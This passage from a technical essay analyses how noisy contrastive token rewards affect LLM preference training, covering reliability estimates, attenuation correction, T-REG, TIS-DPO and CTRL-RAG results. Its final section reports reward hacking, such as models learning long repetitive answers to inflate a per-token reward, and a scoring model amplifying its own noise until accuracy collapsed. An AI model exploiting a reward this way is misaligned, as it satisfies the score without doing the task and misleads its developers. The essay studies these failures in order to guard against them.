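Shen and colleagues also varied the number of unrelated questions, which makes it possible to estimate reliability. They subtracted the token's average log-probability under unrelated questions from its log-probability, and the standard deviation of the difference was 1.10 with one unrelated question and 0.97 with 16. If the questions add independent errors, these figures imply a true variance of 0.92 and an error variance of 0.29 per question, so the reliability with one question is about 0.76. This estimate is rough because it compares different training runs, and it accounts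 only for error from the unrelated questions.

Using 16 questions instead of one did not improve accuracy, which went from 49.8% to 49.4% on the programming test. This is because multiplying the last term by λ = 0.1 divides its error variance by 100, so even with one question it adds an error of only about 0.05 nats to the reward.

### Correcting a correlation for measurement error

The correction for attenuation estimates how strongly two things would correlate if both were measured without error:

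corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose the contrast scores of whole responses correlate at 0.30 with human ratings of quality, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the scores and 0.8 for the ratings. The corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.47.

This correction helps decide what to fix, although the model still trains on the same noisy scores. A corrected value of 0.47 suggests that averaging over more prompts would make the score noticeably better. If the observed correlation were 0.02, the corrected one would be 0.03, and averaging would waste computing time because the score would be measuring the wrong thing.

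Shrinking the scores first is no substitute, because multiplying them all by 0.5 leaves the correlation at 0.30. More generally, Cronbach and Furby warn against estimating correlations from estimated true differences. They recommend instead working from the covariances and dividing by the standard deviation of the true difference.

Rouder and colleagues' corrected correlations were unstable and could exceed 1, and the notes *Standard Formulation* advise against the correction when reliabilities are small. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a language model supplies the quality ratings, those ratings may share errors with the contrast score, such as a bias toward long answers. The correction would then further inflate a correlation that the shared errors had already made too high.

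### Anchoring the score to a better measure

A noisy score can still be useful alongside a more reliable one. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2024) uses DPO to learn which responses are better, and uses contrast scores only to influence how credit is spread over tokens.

Their two prompts ask the model to rewrite a response to make it better or worse, in terms of helpfulness, correctness, coherence and length. The method converts the contrast score e into

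token reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−e)) − 0.5

which always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A token that is three times as probable under the "better" prompt gets 0.25, and even an enormous contrast can't get more than 0.5.

T-REG then adds a second term to the DPO objective that raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers the probability of the others. The weight of this term is near its maximum when the model strongly favors the wrong response in a pair and near zero when it strongly favors the right one, so the token rewards have less effect once the model has learned the preference.

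The preferences came from a reward model, which picked the best and worst of five responses. The table shows the 2024 results for Llama 3 8B, with AlpacaEval 2 figures adjusted for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 |
| T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 |
| T-REG with a constant weight | 48.0 | 35.1 |
| T-REG with token rewards from a DPO model | 49.8 | 36.9 |
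| DPO plus imitation of the whole preferred response | 46.0 | 32.7 |

With a constant weight, most of the benefit disappeared, so how strongly the token rewards were anchored mattered about as much as having them. Replacing the contrast scores with token rewards from a DPO model kept 2.8 of the 3.8 points gained on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.0 of the 4.4 gained on Arena-Hard. Imitating every token of the preferred response was worse than plain DPO, so the gain did not come just from making good responses more probable. T-REG gained less with Gemma 2 9B, 1.4 and 1.6 points on the two benchmarks.

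These gains do not show that the token rewards were accurate. Zhou and colleagues checked the rewards only by looking at examples, such as a wrong answer that DPO rewarded and T-REG penalized. They list the lack of a numerical test as a limitation.

Another way to anchor a score is to use it only when the final answer is correct. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, do this for models that zoom in on parts of an image. Their contrast compares the probability of the model's later text after the region it chose with its probability after a different region nearby. The reward is

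reward = correctness + α × contrast, if the answer is correct

and the contrast lies between −1 and 1. If a correct answer is worth 1 and α is below 1, no error in the contrast can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. On four benchmarks, this reward gave an average accuracy of 75.4%, compared with 74.8% when any use of the zoom tool earned the bonus. After training that started from the contrast-trained model or its counterpart and continued with ordinary rewards, the figures were 77.1% and 75.9%.

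Multiplying by correctness is not always better than adding it. In *CTRL-RAG*, multiplying raised question-answering accuracy from 82.7% to 83.7%, while adding left it unchanged. But on the faithfulness test, multiplying gave 79.3% and adding gave 80.0%.

RLCSD's results were worse without an outcome reward, so the reward seems to be a useful anchor for that method. However, an outcome reward did not prevent the large losses in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Anchoring limits the damage from a bad score only if the score's weight is small enough or its influence is restricted in some other way.

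### Making the true differences larger

Reliability also improves if the two conditions differ more. In the token example, doubling the true contrasts without changing the errors would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

In 2024, *TIS-DPO* compared three ways of creating the contrast. The simplest was to use prompts such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". Another was to train one model to imitate preferred responses and a second to imitate rejected ones. The third was to train one model with DPO on the preferences and a second with the preferences reversed. In each case, the contrast determined how much weight each token got in a final round of DPO.

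The table shows the percentage of Llama 2 7B's responses that a safety classifier judged safe. The training data were either an existing safety dataset or responses that the model itself generated under opposing prompts.

| Training | Existing data (%) | Model's own data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.8 |
| Contrast from prompts | 75.9 | 68.3 |
| Contrast from two imitation models | 89.6 | not tested |
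| Contrast from two DPO models | 96.7 | 81.3 |

On existing data, using prompts hardly improved on DPO, while using two DPO models did far better. The gap was smaller on data the model generated itself. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern when they compared contrast rewards with GPT-4's choices.

The results fit the idea that training creates larger and more reliable contrasts. But unlike the prompted model, the two DPO models had learned from the preference labels, so their contrast may instead have been more valid because it contained more information about what people preferred. Training two models separately can also add errors that do not cancel, which would reduce reliability. *TIS-DPO* did not measure reliability, and newer models may respond to opposing prompts much more strongly than Llama 2 did.

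With random weights, only 21% of responses were safe, compared with 75% when all weights were equal. This is not strong evidence that noisy weights do harm, because the random weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. If they were evenly spread, a quarter were negative. Negative weights reverse training for those tokens, and the real method never produces them.

Tan and colleagues increased the differences by training only on questions for which the calculated log-probabilities had a standard deviation above 10. This raises reliability if the additional variance is true variance, but a large spread can also be a sign of large errors.

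### How training turns random error into systematic error

Classical test theory assumes that measuring people does not change them. But training a model on a reward shifts it toward higher scores, including scores that are high by mistake.

Selection alone causes part of the problem. Suppose an algorithm picks the highest of 100 independent scores like those in the token example, with normally distributed true contrasts and errors. The winning score will average about 0.71 nats, and half of that will be error. Kelley's formula predicts this exactly and estimates the winner's true contrast better than the raw score does, but using it doesn't change which score wins.

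Reusing the same prompts makes the problem worse, because an error that is random across tokens can then bias the trained model. Suppose two tokens are equally good, but the wording of the prompts favors one of them by 0.2 nats in some context. If each update moves the log-odds between the tokens by a tenth of the score difference, the favored token is 7.4 times as likely as the other after 100 updates. If each update uses a new wording instead, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, they mostly cancel, and the typical imbalance is only a factor of 1.2.

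The model can also raise the score in unanticipated ways. Without a length adjustment, the models in *CTRL-RAG* quickly learned to write long, repetitive responses that hit the length limit, because each additional token could add to the total. Dividing the total by the response's length stopped this but also slowed learning. Dividing by the square root of the length let responses grow at first and then level off.

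The scoring model can also change during training, as it does when Tan and colleagues compute the contrast with the model they are training. The probability of that model's responses with the documents rose at first and then stabilized, but their probability without the key document kept falling. The contrast could therefore keep growing even after the probability with the documents had stopped rising. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to rely on the documents. Their accuracy results support this interpretation, since accuracy rose when the documents were available and stayed about the same without them. Still, a reward that can increase just because its subtracted term falls needs an independent check of this kind.

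Shen and colleagues describe a more dramatic failure in a version of CREDIT whose scoring prompt contained the model's own reasoning but no solution. Accuracy on programming questions rose to 57.1% within 35 steps, then fell to 26.7%. Training was stable when a solution replaced the reasoning. Shen and colleagues suggest that, without a solution to anchor it, the scoring model increasingly confirmed its own predictions and amplified noise, but they did not measure the noise.

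A reliability coefficient calculated before training can't rule out such failures, because it describes responses from before the model adapted to the score. One safeguard is to keep a held-out set of prompts with the same meaning as the training prompts. If the average contrast score rises by 0.3 nats with the training prompts but only by 0.1 with the held-out ones, two thirds of the apparent improvement depends on the training prompts' wording. This check would miss a bias that both sets share, so it can't replace tests against correct answers.
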